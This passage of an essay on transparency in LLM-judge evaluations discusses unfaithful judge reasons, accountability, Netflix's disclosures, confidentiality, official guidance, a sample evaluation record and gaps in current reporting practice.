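An LLM judge can make its verdicts look more open than bare scores by writing a reason for each one, even if the reasons aren't faithful. A faithful reason describes what actually led to the verdict, and a reason can be correct without doing that. For example, a judge might reject an answer because it is short, then justify the rejection by citing a price that really is wrong.

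Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the answer. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that LLM judges became more lenient when their instructions signalled that something was at stake. If a judge's written reason discussed only the answer, a reader wouldn't know that the instructions had affected the verdict. The finding is about verdicts and doesn't show how often written reasons are unfaithful, but it is a good argument for publishing the judge's whole prompt along with the rubric.

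Netflix's work on reasons gives indirect evidence. When the judge's reason matches the raters', the judge has named the fault that people saw, but that fault may not have caused the rejection. Kong and colleagues got better evidence by having four generators use the judge's reasons to rewrite the rejected explanations in a sample of 1,000. The share that passed rose with each retry, and the three stronger generators made at least 80% of their possible gain within three or four retries. The reasons therefore probably had something to do with the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of trying again, and the weakest generator's pass rate stayed below 50% even after 12 retries.

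The shop could test faithfulness more directly by changing only the errors the judge cited. Suppose it takes 50 answers that the judge failed for one wrong fact each, corrects those facts and runs the judge again. If 45 pass, the stated reasons mattered to most of the verdicts, but if only ten pass, most of the reasons were incomplete or irrelevant. The shop should also make harmless edits to the same 50 original answers to see how many verdicts change anyway. Software that highlights the words that most influenced a score can also help, but Casabianca and colleagues point out that such explanations aren't always useful and need to be evaluated themselves.

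A judge's stated reasons can save time even if they don't reflect how it reached its verdict. If the judge writes that a delivery price is wrong, an employee can look up the price. Evaluators should therefore publish these reasons as claims to verify, not as a record of the judge's process.

### Approval without responsibility

Layering can also make it harder to find out who is responsible for a bad result. One employee writes the rubric, a supplier provides the judge, an engineer sets the threshold, raters label the sample and a manager signs the report. If the chatbot then tells a customer that a tall wardrobe needs no wall bracket, each of them can blame somebody else. At Lumivate, the failure lay between two layers, because the automated gate did not take the judge's findings into account.

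Neither a rushed human sign-off nor a second model makes a layered evaluation transparent. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether records of AI agents' actions are good enough to answer questions about oversight. It allows evaluators to use an LLM judge but does not treat a prompted model as an "accountability authority". Evaluators must report how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs and how often it disagrees or abstains, so that no single model decides what is correct.

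Evaluators can make human approval more meaningful by recording how often reviewers overrule the judge. A quarter of the answers that the shop's judge fails are acceptable, so a careful reviewer should overturn about five in every 20. The chance that a random 20 contain none to overturn is 0.3%, so a reviewer who confirms all 20 failures is probably not reading the answers. An outsider can notice this from the counts without seeing the answers.

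### What Netflix published

Netflix is a useful test case because Kong and colleagues describe its procedure in far more detail than most companies describe theirs. They explain how the team built its benchmark, tuned the judges, weighted different errors, sampled explanations each week and decided when to raise an alarm. But they withhold the criteria, the names of the models and the protocol for training raters.

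The paper also omits the judges' actual sensitivity and specificity, reporting only how much tuning changed them. A gain of 0.10 in specificity could take a judge from 0.50 to 0.60 or from 0.85 to 0.95, and a judge at 0.60 would let through eight times as many bad explanations as one at 0.95. For the weekly tests, the paper reports that the judges stayed within the range set by the raters, but not what that range was.

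Netflix therefore only partly meets the first two requirements. Its internal records seem good, since it adds the weekly labels to its benchmark and keeps the previous rubric in case a new one fails. People must also approve a new rubric before it goes live, although the judge makes the final decision on individual explanations. The paper doesn't identify who is responsible for that approval or report any outside examination of the labels. Netflix does best on testing after changes, because it draws a new sample every week. The eighth requirement hardly applies, since a blurb about a film rarely affects anyone's rights.

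Netflix could have met more of these requirements with the evidence from its layered evaluation. It could call its three criteria A, B and C and publish four numbers for each: how many explanations both the judge and the raters passed, how many both failed, how many only the judge passed, and how many only the raters passed. Readers could then calculate the error rates without learning anything about Netflix's writing standards. Netflix could also disclose whether the judge and the generator belong to the same model family, which matters because judges can favour their own family's output. The paper discloses a shared family only for the judge and the second model that checks its reasons. Netflix could also state whether the weekly raters see the judge's verdicts before giving their own.

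### Confidentiality and inspection

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to keep private: test data with dangerous content, such as instructions for weapons; methods for defeating a model's safeguards; and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. The institute wants openness to be the default and expects more disclosure when a system carries more risk.

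None of these reasons fits Netflix's criteria very well. Publishing the criteria is unlikely to help anyone cause harm, and keeping them secret does little to prevent the generator from learning the test, because it already receives the judge's complaints. Commercial confidentiality is a more plausible reason. It could justify withholding the wording of the criteria, but it only weakly justifies withholding error rates.

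*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a sensible rule for regulators who rely on benchmarks. Organisations should disclose their procedures, the evaluators' credentials and the tests of validity, but not necessarily the questions still in use. The paper also recommends disclosing how the organisations paid the people who wrote the hardest questions and when they last updated the test. It calls transparency a weak tool that stronger ones depend on, because outsiders can only challenge an evaluation if they know how it worked.

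The Canadian institute distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they give the system's developer. The shop could then publish its rubric and counts, show customers' messages only to an auditor, and send detailed faults to the company that built the chatbot. The auditor could relabel 60 randomly chosen answers from those the panel had labelled, without seeing the panel's labels. If the two sets of labels matched on all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that they would differ on less than about 5% of the rest.

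Inspection still requires the public to trust the auditor. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one or show them only its best records. Auditors should therefore publish who paid them, what they examined and what the company refused to show them. Specialists haven't settled what evaluators should and shouldn't share. Britain's AI Security Institute lists this among the open questions that came up in discussions between governments and the AI industry.

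### What to record and what to publish

Official guidance on running evaluations is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, then built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which is for outside evaluators.

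The network mostly advises evaluators on what to record. They should keep full logs from both the tested model and the LLM judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model in ways that change its abilities. Whenever evaluators adjust the test, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also compare the judge with people on a representative sample, and the network suggests PPI as one way to make the results more reliable.

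The Canadian institute focuses more on what readers need. It asks evaluators to disclose the automated judge's version and prompt, the instructions for human raters, how much of the automated scoring people checked, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for a confidence interval on nearly every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

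Neither guide specifically asks evaluators to publish sensitivity and specificity, or to disclose whether raters saw the judge's verdict first. Arawjo also complains that official guidelines often call for better statistics without recommending methods, particularly for small samples.

Other proposals fill some of these gaps. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) set out 45 questions about an LLM judge, from who will use the result to when the evaluator stopped tuning. They want evaluators to report the set-ups they tried and rejected, and to retest a judge whenever they use it for a new purpose. The questions come from a review of earlier research, so it is unclear how well busy teams would answer them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's performance separately for each category of harm, testing it on current models' outputs,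 and releasing calibration sets so that others can check newer judges. Evaluators should still keep part of each calibration set private.

### A sample record

The record below applies this advice to the shop's 10,000 answers. The counts and results come from the earlier examples, and the other details are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| System and decision | Customer-service chatbot, release 12. The shop will keep it if at least 75% of its answers are acceptable |
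| Responsible person | Head of customer service, who can withdraw the chatbot or this result |
| Outputs | All 10,000 answers from 2 November 2026 |
| Rubric | Version 4, attached. Raters fail doubtful answers |
| Judge | Exact model name, version and provider, attached with the full prompt and settings. One run per answer. Not from the chatbot's model family |
| Repeat test | A second run on 200 answers changed 4 verdicts |
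| Human labels | Majority of three trained employees, who did not see the judge's verdicts. In training, two of them agreed on 90 of 100 answers (kappa 0.69) |
| Sample | 400 answers picked at random, none of them used for tuning |
| Judge and panel | Both passed 300 and both failed 50. The judge alone passed 34, and the panel alone passed 16 |
| Judge's accuracy | Sensitivity 0.95 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.97), specificity 0.60 (0.49 to 0.69) |
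| Result | 79.3% acceptable (95% interval 76.1% to 82.5%), using PPI++, which the shop chose before labelling. The judge's uncorrected figure was 84% |
| Last word | The judge on most answers. An employee on every answer about fixing furniture to a wall, who changed 31 of 204 |
| Limitations | One day's answers. Too few labels to give a separate figure for wall fixings |
| Conflicts of interest | The shop tested its own system with its own staff |
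| Withheld | Customers' messages, for privacy. An auditor may inspect them, with all verdicts and reasons, for 12 months |
| Next test | After any change to the chatbot, the judge or the rubric, and by February 2027 at the latest |
| Complaints | Customers can ask an employee to review any answer |

The four counts are probably the most useful entry, because a reader can use them with the judge's overall pass rate to recalculate the judge's accuracy and the corrected result. The record also lists the 84% beside the 79.3%, so readers can see how much the correction matters. The whole interval is above 75%, which supports keeping the chatbot. The shop has made it possible to meet the sixth requirement, but hasn't met it yet because no outsider has examined the evaluation.

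Most customers would want something shorter, such as "In our own test, people accepted about four in five of the chatbot's answers." A small business with little time should at least record the four counts, the sampling method, the judge's version and whether the raters worked blind, because it can't reconstruct most of them later.

### How far current practice falls short

Published evaluations rarely contain this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

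Developers' own reports disclosed the fewest settings. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. Evaluators often get different results, and without the settings a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the test, the model or a mistake. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

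Reuel and colleagues also found that documentation for the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields they looked for. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. They had matching documentation records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many of the empty fields may reflect information that their software hadn't collected. The fields that nobody had filled in included links to preregistered plans and whether a benchmark is still in use. The gap between developers and outsiders is better evidence of poor reporting because it comes from comparing results for the same models and benchmarks, although it could also depend on where the software looked.

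The audit covers evaluations of all kinds and doesn't measure how often evaluators publish a judge's error rates. The evidence on judges is less systematic. Chehbouni and colleagues report that studies often name a judge only as "ChatGPT", without the version, or leave out settings and parts of the prompt. Nobody can repeat such a test exactly once the supplier changes the model. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics, so most of the others probably gave no margin of error.

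In *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's website, Anthropic argues that different voluntary commitments require similar information at inconsistent levels of detail, and that the G7's reporting framework begins to fix this. Anthropic has an interest in simpler reporting, but its complaint is plausible. If one company publishes a judge's error rates and another writes only that it "validated" its judge, both have described their evaluation method, but a reader can't compare them. A common questionnaire would solve this only if it required companies to report the error rates.
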